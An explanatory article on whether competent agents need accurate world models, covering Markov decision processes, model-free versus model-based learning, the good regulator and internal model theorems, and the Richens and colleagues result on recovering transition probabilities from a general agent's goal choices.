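# Whether good decision-making requires an accurate world model

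## The question and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence, a world model predicts the likely results of an agent's action in a given situation. An agent is anything that repeatedly chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot, a game-playing program or an animal. Some artificial agents plan by running a world model before they act, while others act well without having been trained to predict consequences. Researchers have long disagreed about whether good decision-making requires a world model and how accurate the model has to be. The answer matters to engineers because accurate models of complicated environments are hard to learn.

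*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) partly answers the question. It proves that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices alone reveal how its environment behaves. Concluding from this that good agents need accurate world models takes several further steps, and most of the disagreement is about those steps.

### States, actions and values

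The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). These probabilities make up the transition function. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Each step also yields a numerical reward r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The same process without the reward and discount is called a controlled Markov process. Richens and colleagues use this setting because their agents pursue many goals instead of one fixed reward.

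For example, a warehouse robot has to reach its charger. It can drive up a ramp, where each attempt takes one move and succeeds with probability 0.8. Otherwise, its wheels slip and it ends up back where it started. It can also go through a corridor, which takes two moves and never fails. Reaching the charger earns a reward of 1, nothing else earns a reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. "Always take the ramp" is a policy. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as a further input, so that a single rule covers the charger, the loading bay and any other destination. The value function V(s) of a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onward while it follows that policy. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can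 come next:

V(s) = Σ P(s′|s,a) × [r + γV(s′)]

Here a is the action that the policy gives in s, and the sum is over every possible next state s′. For the ramp policy the equation is V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, because a robot that slips gets no reward and is still in the same place one step later. This gives a value of about 0.976. In the corridor the robot gets its reward of 1 one step later than on the ramp, so the corridor's value is 0.9, and the robot should take the ramp.

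That calculation is a small piece of planning, which means computing a policy or an action from a model. An agent can plan in advance or at the moment of decision. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes model predictive control, a common method of planning at the moment of decision. The agent plans a sequence of actions over a limited horizon, executes only the first, and then plans again from the resulting state.

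Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one. A robot that always takes the corridor has a regret of about 0.076 per trip. For agents that have goals instead of rewards, Richens and colleagues express the shortfall as a ratio. An agent has failure rate δ if its probability of achieving each goal in some set is at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any policy could reach. The name can mislead because δ measures the shortfall from that highest probability, not how often the agent fails. Suppose the goal is to be at the charger after a single move, and the best policy succeeds 80% of the time. An agent with δ = 0.1 must then succeed at least 72% of the time, and a perfect agent, with δ = 0, still fails 20% of the time.

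### What counts as a world model

Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of the transition function whose error stays within some bound ε. The robot's world model would contain a probability near 0.8 for the ramp and near 1 for each of the two legs of the corridor. One-step predictions are enough in a Markov environment, because an agent can chain them to work out where any policy leads.

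Zhu uses the term more loosely, for any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. That definition suits an introduction to a wide-ranging field, but it is too broad for asking what decisions require, because it includes representations that an agent cannot use to predict what would happen if it acted differently.

The term "world model" is sometimes used for a representation of the current state. A robot might have an internal variable that means "I am at the foot of the ramp". That variable gives the robot's location but not its odds of slipping. Researchers have found variables of this sort inside neural networks, such as ones that encode the position on a game board, and these are also called world models. Zhu similarly points out that a latent representation, a network's compressed summary of what it has observed, does not by itself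 specify how the environment evolves.

A video generator is closer to a world model because it captures change, predicting the next frames of a film from the earlier ones. But it usually doesn't take the action into account. Zhu explains that this kind of predictor averages over the behaviour in its training data. If engineers train one on footage of a robot that nearly always uses the corridor, it will forecast a robot entering the corridor, whichever way the real robot is about to turn. Choosing between the two routes requires a separate forecast for each action. Engineers can sometimes add the action later by training a second network to infer which action would produce a predicted change, though Zhu warns that some predicted changes may be impossible to produce with any available action.

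### One update of each kind

An agent that does not know the transition function has to learn from experience. Reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward by trial and error, has two families of methods for this. Model-free methods learn values or a policy directly, while model-based methods train a predictor of the environment and use it to choose or learn actions.

Q-learning is a standard model-free method. The agent keeps a table of numbers Q(s,a), each an estimate of the total discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it adjusts one entry:

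Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α × [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Suppose every entry starts at zero and α is 0.5. The robot tries the ramp and arrives, so its entry for the ramp rises to 0.5. On the next trip it slips back to the start, where the best entry is now 0.5. The target for the update is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the entry falls to 0.475. The robot can then discard its record of the trip. Each failure has lowered a value slightly, but the table doesn't record how often the ramp fails.

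A simple model-based learner keeps counts instead. It estimates P(s′|s,a) as the number of times action a in state s led to s′, divided by the number of times it tried a in s. After seven arrivals in ten attempts on the ramp, the estimate is 0.7. The robot uses 0.7 in the Bellman equation rather than the true 0.8, gets a value of about 0.959 for the ramp, and still prefers the ramp to the corridor. If an eleventh attempt ends in a slip, the estimate drops to about 0.64 and the robot recomputes every value that depends on it.

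The two learners respond differently when the task changes. Suppose the warehouse introduces a penalty of 0.2 for every slip. The Q-learner has to drive around to learn how the penalty affects its values. The counting robot can replan without making a trip once it has the new reward rule, but the error of 0.1 in its probability estimate, which did no harm in the old task, now makes it choose the wrong route. With its estimate of 0.7, it values the ramp at about 0.877, worse than the corridor. With the true probability, the ramp is worth about 0.927 and is still the better route.

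### Four claims that share a slogan

Someone who holds that good decisions require an accurate world model may have any of four claims in mind.

The information claim is that an agent's policy carries the information in a model. An observer who could only ask the agent what it would do to achieve various goals could compute the transition probabilities from its answers. This is called extraction, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns this claim. The mechanism claim is that some part of the agent predicts the results of possible actions, and that the agent's choices depend on those predictions. Richens and colleagues say they have not proved this, though the word "contain" in their title can suggest it. The accuracy claim is that the model, in either sense, must be close to the truth. The training claim is an engineering claim that agents turn out better when their designers train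 a model explicitly.

Each of these can be true when the others are false. Suppose a policy is an enormous lookup table, with one action for every combination of history and goal. An observer might well recover the ramp's slip rate from the entries, even though the table predicts nothing when it runs. The counting robot does plan with a model, but it has only one task and takes the ramp. It would have made the same choice at any probability of arrival above 0.47, so an observer learns only that the ramp works often enough to beat the corridor. Richens and colleagues add that an agent may learn a good model but plan badly with it, so that its behaviour doesn't reveal the model.

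A good decision doesn't require an accurate estimate either. Before the penalty for slipping was added, any estimate above 0.47 was good enough. Afterwards the robot needed one above 0.74, and its choice of route still revealed almost nothing about the exact figure. An accurate model could also be necessary without anyone having to train it deliberately, if model-free training produces it as a by-product. Training a model explicitly can help even an agent that ends up with no separate model to consult. Zhu describes systems that train a policy on trajectories from a learned model, after which the policy selects actions directly, without planning.

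Researchers also conflate these claims. Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that learning a world model "cannot be avoided", and that this removes a key motivation for model-free methods and provides one for explicitly model-based designs. This conclusion is less well supported than the theorem. If every sufficiently general agent acquires the information anyway, an engineer could just as reasonably keep using model-free training and get a world model without designing one. The choice depends on how much data and computation each approach needs, which the theorem does not quantify. Richens and colleagues give other reasons for explicit models, including sample efficiency (learning from less experience) and safety, but those need separate evidence.

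### Craik, Brooks and Sutton

The mechanism claim is much older than reinforcement learning. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) suggested that an organism may carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, and try out alternatives on the model before choosing one. In Craik's three steps, a person designing a bridge translates the outside situation into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into a prediction about the bridge, without having to build one and send a train over it. According to *What are mental models?*, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had proposed something similar in 1896, that reasoning is experimenting on a mental diagram.

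Craik thought such a model has to resemble its object only "in the aspects under consideration at any moment". His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but adds up oscillations the way tides do. He added that any working model must break down somewhere, because it is a different thing from what it imitates. Craik therefore accepted the mechanism claim but only a modest version of the accuracy claim.

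As Richens and colleagues summarise "Intelligence without representation" (1991), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from loops of perception and action with no explicit representation of the world. On this view, a robot need not maintain an internal copy of a room when its sensors can observe the room directly. Brooks's laboratory had robots to support the argument. One of them, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting soda cans and retained nothing for longer than three seconds. The part of Herbert that spotted a can steered the robot into position but sent no message to the arm, which started to move when it registered that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can.

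Herbert appeared to onlookers to plan paths and build maps, but it did neither. This is a reason not to infer the mechanism claim from competent behaviour. However, Herbert is poor evidence about general agents, because it had one job and its builders had worked out the rules for that job in advance. Brooks also allowed partial models for particular tasks, and a later robot from his laboratory built a map of landmarks and navigated by it.

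By the time that essay appeared, Richard Sutton had already built agents that combined quick reactions with a learned model. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presents Dyna, a design that applies one learning process alternately to the real world and to the agent's model of it. In a navigation task, his system learned by trial and error, learned a model and planned routes at the same time. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes execution as fully reactive, with no planning between perception and action, which is close to what Brooks wanted from a robot. Dyna plans with its learned models even though the same paper calls them "ofttimes incorrect".

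## What a policy for a single task reveals about its environment

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky action, which gives a reward of 1 with probability p and nothing otherwise. To maximise its expected reward, the agent should take the risky action if p is above 0.5 and the safe action if p is below it. An observer who knows the rewards but not p can tell from the agent's choice whether p is above or below 0.5. If all values of p seemed equally likely beforehand, the observer gains one bit of information from the first choice and none from watching the agent repeat it.

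An observer can learn far more about p by varying the safe payoff. If the agent prefers the risky action to a certain 0.5, the observer can raise the safe payoff to 0.75, then keep moving it up or down according to the agent's choices, halving the step each time. The agent switches where the safe payoff equals p, so ten choices locate p to within a thousandth. An agent that gets all such choices right has to know p, or something equivalent to it, while an agent that only ever meets a safe payoff of 0.5 needs just one bit, whether p exceeds 0.5.

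Researchers nevertheless often cite two older theorems as proof that doing even one task well requires a model. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani finds examples in psychology, neuroscience and robotics, and argues that both theorems rely on too weak a notion of a model.

### The good regulator theorem

The older of the two comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, describe a regulator that faces a system. S stands for what happens in the system, R for what the regulator does, and Z for the outcome, which S and R determine together. At an airport, S might include the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, R the events in the control tower, and Z all the possible results, good or bad.

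Conant and Ashby first describe good regulation as keeping Z within a set of good outcomes, but their proof uses a different standard. A regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

Suppose that in some state s the regulator sometimes picks an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall lowers the entropy. Going from a 60/40 split to 70/30, for example, lowers it from 0.97 bits to 0.88. So if a regulator has reached the minimum entropy, all the actions it uses in s lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing the entropy. Doing this in every state leaves a single action for each, so R is a deterministic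 function of S. Conant and Ashby call the result the simplest optimal regulator, and they count the function as a model of the system.

Conant and Ashby concede that other regulators can do equally well without being models in this sense, though they consider those regulators unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that this is a weaker claim than Conant and Ashby's title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

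The bigger weakness is that any function from S to R qualifies as a model, even a constant one. Thobani imagines a golfer on a green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. The simplest regulator holds the putter at one arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. That angle is a constant function of the hole's location, so it counts as a model of the location even though the golfer ignores it. By the same definition, every deterministic policy, good or bad, is a model of its environment.

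The entropy standard also has a problem, because a regulator can make an outcome predictable without making it good. In a discussion of a proposed repair, one contributor gives the example of a regulator that does nothing, so the streets are always full of garbage. Thobani mentions a more charitable reading, on which holding an outcome steady is the hard part and choosing where to hold it is a separate matter, but this reading doesn't address the case of the constant putter.

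Like Conant and Ashby, Virgo and colleagues aim to show that every good regulator has a model of what it regulates, but they define a model differently. They call an agent a good regulator if there is some set of good joint states that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. They prove that an observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently as sensor readings come in. The theorem needs few assumptions and covers both an animal regulating its own temperature and a thermostat regulating a room's. But the beliefs may be trivial, and another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same agent.

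### Storing information before the game is known

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, looks for conditions under which a regulator must have a meaningful model. Conant and Ashby's proof lets the regulator see the state S directly, so it has nothing to infer. Wentworth gives it only some evidence X about S, and changes the goal from low entropy to high expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator's action then depends only on the posterior P(S|X), the probability of each possible state given X. But the regulator need not compute those probabilities, since a lookup table would behave identically.

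Wentworth's main change is to split the problem into two stages. The regulator first receives X and stores a summary of it, M. It receives a second input, Y, only after storing M. Y determines which game the regulator has to play, and it must choose its action using only M and Y.

In the example of the safe and risky actions, let S be whether the risky action would pay out today, X a report that bears on this, and Y the safe payoff. If Y is always 0.5, M can be a single bit, "risky" or "safe". Suppose instead that Y can take any value between 0 and 1. If one report makes a payout 60% likely and another makes it 70% likely, the best action differs between them when Y is 0.65, so the regulator must store them differently. If two reports both make a payout 60% likely, the best action is the same for both whatever Y is, so a regulator that stores no more than it needs will store them identically.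 M therefore corresponds one-to-one with the posterior.

The general result has four conditions. The regulator must make optimal decisions, carry information from an earlier moment to a later one, and store as little as it can. The games must also be varied enough that any two different posteriors require different actions in at least one game. Without the storage condition, M must still determine the posterior but could be a copy of X. If there is only one game, the argument no longer shows that M must be detailed.

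A world model requires more than a posterior over the current state, but S can also stand for unknown transition probabilities, with X as the agent's past experience. The games then have to be more complex. Suppose an agent starts with a uniform prior over p, the probability that the risky action pays out. After either three payouts in four attempts or 39 in 58, it expects a payout next time with probability 2/3, so no choice of safe payoff can distinguish the two records. A game that pays only if the risky action succeeds twice in a row can distinguish them. The chance of winning is about 0.476 after the short record and 0.448 after the long one, because the short record leaves a very high p more plausible. With a safe payoff of 0.46, the agent should gamble after the short record but not after the long one.

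A commenter on Wentworth's post objects that M by itself doesn't contain the posterior, because the same M can be optimal for different systems. To recover the posterior, someone who found the number 17 in the regulator's memory would also need to know how the regulator acts on it. The commenter agrees that the regulator as a whole encodes the posterior, which is enough for the information claim.

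### A model of the disturbance

Control engineers have a more rigorous theorem about a narrower kind of model. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved it in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975) and *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976). It applies to linear controllers that keep some quantity exactly on target even when the system's parameters shift slightly. Such a controller must use feedback from the quantity it regulates, and its feedback loop must contain a model of the dynamics of the outside signals, meaning the target it has to follow and the disturbances it has to cancel.

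Integral control is the standard example. A room that loses heat at a steady 600 watts needs 600 watts of heating to hold its temperature. A simple controller might supply 300 watts for every degree the room is below its target. The room then settles two degrees below the target, because only an error of two degrees produces 600 watts. Raising the supply to 3,000 watts per degree shrinks the error to 0.2 degrees but can't remove it. An integral controller instead adds up the error over time and sets the heating in proportion to the total. The total grows while the room is too cold and stops changing once the room settles at its target, so the heater continues to supply 600 watts with no error.

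The running total is the internal model. When the error is zero, the total stays constant, as the heat loss does. If the disturbance rose and fell in a regular wave, the controller would need a component that oscillates at the same frequency.

This is a very small model, with no figures for the room's size or insulation and no way to predict what an extra 100 watts would do. The controller needs only a model of a signal that its own actions do not affect, not a world model. An engineer still needs some knowledge of the room to choose settings that keep the loop stable, but the principle doesn't require the controller to contain it. According to *Regulation without calibration* (2025), integral control is the reason most industrial controllers exist, and for constant signals its one-number model is often sufficient as well as necessary. That is good evidence against any general claim that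 precise control requires a detailed model.

*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) extends the principle beyond linear systems, using only sets and functions. One of its assumptions is that while tracking is perfect, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) calls this a strong assumption that many control strategies violate. For example, a controller that has to keep a noisy quantity within a margin must react to the noise even while it is succeeding.

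Under Wonham's assumptions, each state of the outside signal corresponds to a different state of the controller, so a constant putter would no longer count as a model of a moving hole. Thobani argues that the definition is still too permissive and gives a bicycle's suspension spring as a counterexample. The spring's length varies with the height of the ground under the wheel and stays constant while the ground is level, so the spring satisfies the criteria even though it predicts nothing about the road ahead.

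### Counting the bits in an optimal policy

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much one optimal policy reveals about its environment. The environment has n states and m actions, and the agent sees the state and has one fixed action for each, so there are mⁿ possible policies. An observer knows the reward function but nothing about the transition probabilities, and so starts by treating every possible set of them as equally likely (a uniform prior). The observer then learns which policy is optimal.

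Harwood and colleagues prove that a policy for a single task provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about its environment. The reward can be any non-constant function of the state. The result covers discounted rewards, average rewards and, with a minor exception for one-step tasks, total rewards over a fixed period.

The proof treats each possible environment as a point in a space and divides the space into regions, one for each policy, containing the environments where that policy is optimal. The regions all have the same volume. Given any two policies, we can swap the transition probabilities of their chosen actions in every state where those actions differ. The second policy then moves through the states exactly as the first did before the swap, and it earns the same reward because the reward depends only on states. The swap therefore turns every environment where the first policy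 is optimal into one where the second is, and it preserves volume because it only rearranges the transition probabilities.

Environments where two policies tie have no total volume, so they don't affect the count. The difference in value between two policies is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, which means it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Harwood and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing an environment where one policy does better. The mⁿ equal regions therefore fill the space, and learning which one contains the true environment divides the remaining volume by mⁿ, whose base-2 logarithm is n log m.

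With 20 states and 5 actions, the optimal policy carries 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. Each of the 100 state-action pairs has 20 possible next states, whose probabilities must add up to one, so the environment has 100 × 19 = 1,900 free probabilities. Spread evenly, the 46 bits would narrow the range of each probability by less than 2%. Fixing every probability to within about 0.01 would take roughly 7,000 bits, so an observer would need optimal policies for at least 150 different rewards, and more if the information in those policies overlapped.

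A list of 20 choices among five actions can carry at most 46 bits of information. Harwood and colleagues show that a reward-maximising policy carries the full amount about its environment, however simple the reward. They also show that with any other continuous prior, an observer gains at most n log m on average, and gains all of it if the prior treats the actions as interchangeable. Someone who already knows that the brake slows a car doesn't treat the actions as interchangeable, and will usually learn less from watching a good driver.

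The result applies only to exactly optimal policies without randomness or memory, in environments where the agent sees the whole state. Harwood and colleagues leave the other cases to future work and make no claim about how an agent stores the information.

The 46 bits also consist of comparisons between actions, for example that the third action in a given state leads to better prospects than the other four. Very different transition probabilities can produce the same comparisons, and research on value equivalence uses this freedom to simplify models. Even an agent's choices across many goals may not remove the ambiguity. Richens and colleagues prove that if the agent is myopic, considering only its next step, its choices need not determine the transition probabilities.

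## Why competence at many goals fixes the transition probabilities

When an observer varies a safe payoff, the agent's choices show how likely it thinks a gamble is to succeed. For their theorem in *General agents need world models*, published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Richens and colleagues get the same effect with goals instead of payoffs. The agent can achieve each goal either by making a transition happen at most a certain number of times or by making it happen more often than that. Its first action shows which option it is attempting. As the observer raises the number, the agent switches from one option to the other, and the switching point gives an estimate of the transition's probability.

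### Environments, goals and agents

The environment is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can see the whole state. The environment must be stationary, meaning that its transition probabilities never change, and communicating, meaning that from any state some sequence of actions has a chance of reaching any other. A warehouse where a robot can drive off the loading dock and break is not communicating, because no later action can return the robot to a working state.

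The goals come from linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. A basic goal pairs a set of acceptable states and actions with a time, which can be "now", "next" (at the following step) or "eventually" (at any later time, with no deadline). Basic goals can form a sequence, whose depth is the number of basic goals in it. For example, a goal of depth 2 might require a cleaning robot to reach the kitchen eventually and turn on the dishwasher at the next step. If the robot reaches the kitchen and does something else, it fails, even if it comes back later to turn on the dishwasher.

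A goal can also allow more than one sequence of sub-goals. Suppose the robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. Two sequences satisfy this goal, each with three sub-goals. The depth of a combined goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, which is 3 here.

The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that never randomises. It can use the whole history, since what it should do next may depend on how often something has already happened. Its failure rate must be at most δ for every goal of depth n or less.

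*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) illustrates these definitions with an agent that moves along five positions in a row. The actions "left" and "right" work with probabilities p_L and p_R, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Moving outwards from either end takes it back to the centre. The goal is to reach one of the ends eventually and be at the centre one step later. An agent that always goes left succeeds with probability p_L, one that always goes right succeeds with probability p_R, and no policy has a higher chance of success than the larger of the two.

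For every transition, with true probability p = P(s′|s,a), Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices determine an estimate p̂ that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.17 for an agent competent to depth 21 and at most 0.05 for one competent to depth 201. Halving the error takes about four times the depth. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster than this, as the sum of a term proportional to δ/√n and a term proportional to 1/n.

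### Few successes or many

Suppose an observer wants to know how often a robot gets through a stiff door when it pushes. Here s is the position in front of the closed door, a is the action of pushing, and s′ is the position on the other side. In each attempt, the robot eventually reaches s and pushes, and the attempt succeeds if the robot is at s′ one step later. The observer picks a number of attempts N and a threshold k, and gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. In the low goal, the robot immediately takes action a and then makes N attempts, of which at most k succeed. In the high goal, it immediately takes a different action b and then makes N attempts, of which more than k succeed.

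Ten attempts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible orders of success and failure. Each order is a separate sequence of sub-goals that belongs to either the low or the high goal. Each sequence has one sub-goal for the opening action and two for every attempt, so N attempts need a depth of 2N + 1, which is 21 for ten attempts.

The opening action only commits the robot to the low goal or the high goal. The two goals start with different actions, so the robot can't pursue both, and an observer can tell from its first move which one it has chosen. Any other opening action guarantees failure, so no agent with δ below 1 will take one.

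The next step in the proof is to work out the best possible chance of achieving each goal. Once the robot has pushed, it can't affect the outcome. It controls only how it gets back to the door, which doesn't matter as long as it gets there. In a finite, communicating environment it always can, because from every state some action has a chance of taking it one step closer to the door. If it ends up somewhere else, it tries again from there, and because there is no deadline, it reaches the door with probability 1.

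It remains to rule out some cleverer route that improves the odds. Richens and colleagues do this by adding an imaginary action that takes the agent straight back to s from anywhere. An extra action cannot reduce the best achievable probability. Yet even with this one, the agent gets only N independent attempts that succeed with probability p each. The number of successes X therefore has a binomial distribution:

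P(X = r) = N! / (r!(N−r)!) × pʳ(1−p)ᴺ⁻ʳ

The best possible chance is P(X ≤ k) for the low goal and P(X > k) for the high goal. An optimal agent picks whichever is larger. An agent with failure rate δ has some latitude, but it may pick the low goal only if

P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1−δ) × P(X > k)

and the high goal only if the same inequality holds with the two sides exchanged. At k = N the low goal is certain to succeed and the high goal is impossible, so the agent must pick the low goal there. The observer looks for the smallest k at which it does so, called k*, and divides it by N to get the estimate. For an optimal agent, k* is a median of X. A binomial median is always within one of the mean Np, which is why k*/N is close to p.

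### Ten attempts at a probability of 0.3

If the door opens 30% of the time and the robot makes ten attempts, the chances are as follows.

| k | Low goal: at most k successes | High goal: more than k successes | Choice if δ = 0 or 0.2 | Choice if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | high | high |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | high | high |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | high | either |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | low | either |
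| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | low | low |
| 5 | 0.953 | 0.047 | low | low |

An optimal agent switches at k = 3, so the estimate is 0.3, which happens to be exactly right. An agent with δ = 0.2 must also switch at k = 3. At k = 2 the low goal has a chance of 0.383 and the high goal 0.617, and the agent needs at least 80% of 0.617, or 0.494, so it can't pick the low goal. With δ = 0.5 it needs only 0.309, so it may switch at k = 2. It may also still pick the high goal at k = 3, since 0.350 is more than half of 0.650, but it can't at k = 4. So it switches at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

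An observer who doesn't know p has to infer it from where the agent switches. If an optimal agent switches at 3 out of 10, p must be between about 0.26 and 0.36, because outside that range the median would not be 3. If the observer knows only that δ is at most 0.5, a switch at 3 is compatible with any p from about 0.20 to 0.42.

### From the switching point to the bound

At k* the agent picks the low goal, and at k* − 1 it picked the high one. Each choice gives an inequality, and a little algebra turns them into

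P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1−δ)/(2−δ)  and  P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1−δ)/(2−δ)

With δ = 0 the right-hand sides are 1/2, so k* is a median of the distribution. With δ = 0.5 they are 1/3. In general, k* can't be far out in either tail, because too little probability lies beyond such a point.

The one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality determines how far out it can be. In any distribution, the probability of a value t or more standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1+t²), and the same is true below the mean. If k* is t standard deviations from the mean, then (1−δ)/(2−δ) can be no more than 1/(1+t²), which rearranges to t² ≤ 1/(1−δ). The standard deviation of X is √(Np(1−p)), so

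|k* − Np| ≤ √( Np(1−p) / (1−δ) )

Dividing both sides by N gives the error of the estimate. N attempts need depth n = 2N + 1, so replacing N with (n−1)/2 gives the bound in the theorem.

In the example with p = 0.3 and depth 21, the bound is 0.145 for δ = 0 and 0.205 for δ = 0.5, while the actual error is zero in the first case and at most 0.1 in the second. The bound is loose because it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a given mean and variance, and a binomial has thinner tails than the worst of those distributions.

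For small δ, Richens and colleagues replace Chebyshev's inequality with a comparison to the normal curve. Near the middle of the curve, a failure rate of δ lets the switching point move by about 0.63δ standard deviations. The standard deviation of X/N shrinks as 1/√N, which produces the δ/√n term. The 1/n term arises because k is a whole number and the binomial is not exactly normal. If the number of attempts in the example increases from 10 to 100, an agent with δ = 0.5 must switch between 28 and 32, so the error is at most 0.02, while the general bound is still 0.065.

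With ten attempts, k* has eleven possible values, so an observer who halves the range with each question needs four questions to find it. If the agent's choices jump back and forth within the margin of error it is allowed, the observer can use any point where it picks the low goal immediately after the high one, because the proof uses only those two choices. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, so estimating all of them at this resolution takes 8,000 questions.

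The agent doesn't know in advance which goals the observer will ask about, so it has to be competent at more than those. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) put the requirement at d × n² × m goals for depth d, n states and m actions, which is 42,000 for the same environment at depth 21. This is a tiny fraction of the goals the theorem assumes the agent is competent at, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes points out. Weaker assumptions than competence at all of them are enough.

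### Rare transitions

The bound limits the absolute error, so the relative error can be large for unlikely events. For a transition with probability 0.01 and ten attempts, it allows an optimal agent's estimate to be off by 0.03, three times the true value. Whenever the probability is below about 0.067, an optimal agent will pick the low goal even at k = 0, betting that the event never happens. It would make the same choices if the event were impossible, so the extraction procedure returns an estimate of zero both for an impossible event and for one that happens once in twenty attempts.

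Making more attempts solves the problem only slowly. Suppose a robot's brakes slip on one stop in a thousand. Until the goal involves at least 693 stops, which takes a depth of 1,387, an optimal agent makes the same choices it would make if the brakes never slipped. An agent with δ = 0.5 may treat the slip as impossible until the goal involves 1,099 stops. In shorter tasks, ignoring the slip does not push the agent past its allowed failure rate.

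Other goals of the same depth may give more information. If the environment contains something like a fair coin, an observer could ask the agent to choose between a slip at a single stop and nine heads in a row. An optimal agent's choice would show whether slips are more or less common than one in 512, at a depth of only 19. But this depends on what else is in the environment, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

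At the other extreme, the error bound is zero for transitions that are certain or impossible, because p(1−p) is zero. An agent with any failure rate δ below 1 never picks a goal that cannot succeed when the alternative can. For an impossible transition, it therefore picks the low goal from the start, and the estimate is exactly zero. The observer can't conclude from an estimate of zero that the error is zero, because the bound depends on the true p.

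### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about myopic agents, whose only goals are to be in some set of states at the next step. An agent can be optimal at all such goals even if we can't infer any limit on any transition probability from its choices.

To be optimal, a myopic agent needs to know only which action gives it the best chance of landing in each possible set of target states. Suppose an observer has a complete list of these best actions. Any such list is compatible with an environment in which all actions have the same effect, because every choice is then optimal. In such an environment, the probability of reaching s′, P(s′|s,a), could be anything from 0 to 1, so the observer can't rule out any value.

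The conclusion holds even without the exact ties between actions that this proof relies on, which matters because real actions seldom have identical effects. Suppose the true environment is altered so that the agent's action works as before only 1% of the time, and the other 99% of the time the next state is drawn from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the action. The fixed distribution adds the same amount to every action's chance of reaching any given set of targets, so the best action for each set stays the same. But the probability of reaching s′ now depends almost entirely on the fixed distribution, so it could be nearly anything.

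If the agent picks a over b when the target is s′, an observer can infer that a is at least as likely as b to lead there. The observer can't determine the size of any probability from such comparisons, and an optimal policy for one task has a similar limitation. The low and high goals avoid this limitation because both involve the same action in the same state, so the agent compares the frequency of one outcome with a number. A myopic goal can't set up this comparison because the agent has no earlier move with which to commit itself to success or failure.

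A depth of 3 is enough to find out whether the door opens more or less than half the time. With one attempt and k = 0, the low goal is that the push fails and the high goal is that it works. The agent's first action shows which is more likely.

The lay summary of *General agents need world models* concludes that there is "no capability without understanding", and that agents can't do things unless they learn an accurate model of the task. The myopic theorem provides a counterexample, an agent that performs perfectly at an enormous number of goals even though its choices don't fix any transition probability. For varied goals to force an agent's policy to encode a model, they must also extend over several steps.

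### What the experiment tested

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on eleven different amounts of experience, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps, collected by a policy that acted at random. For each amount, they trained ten agents on different trajectories and averaged the results.

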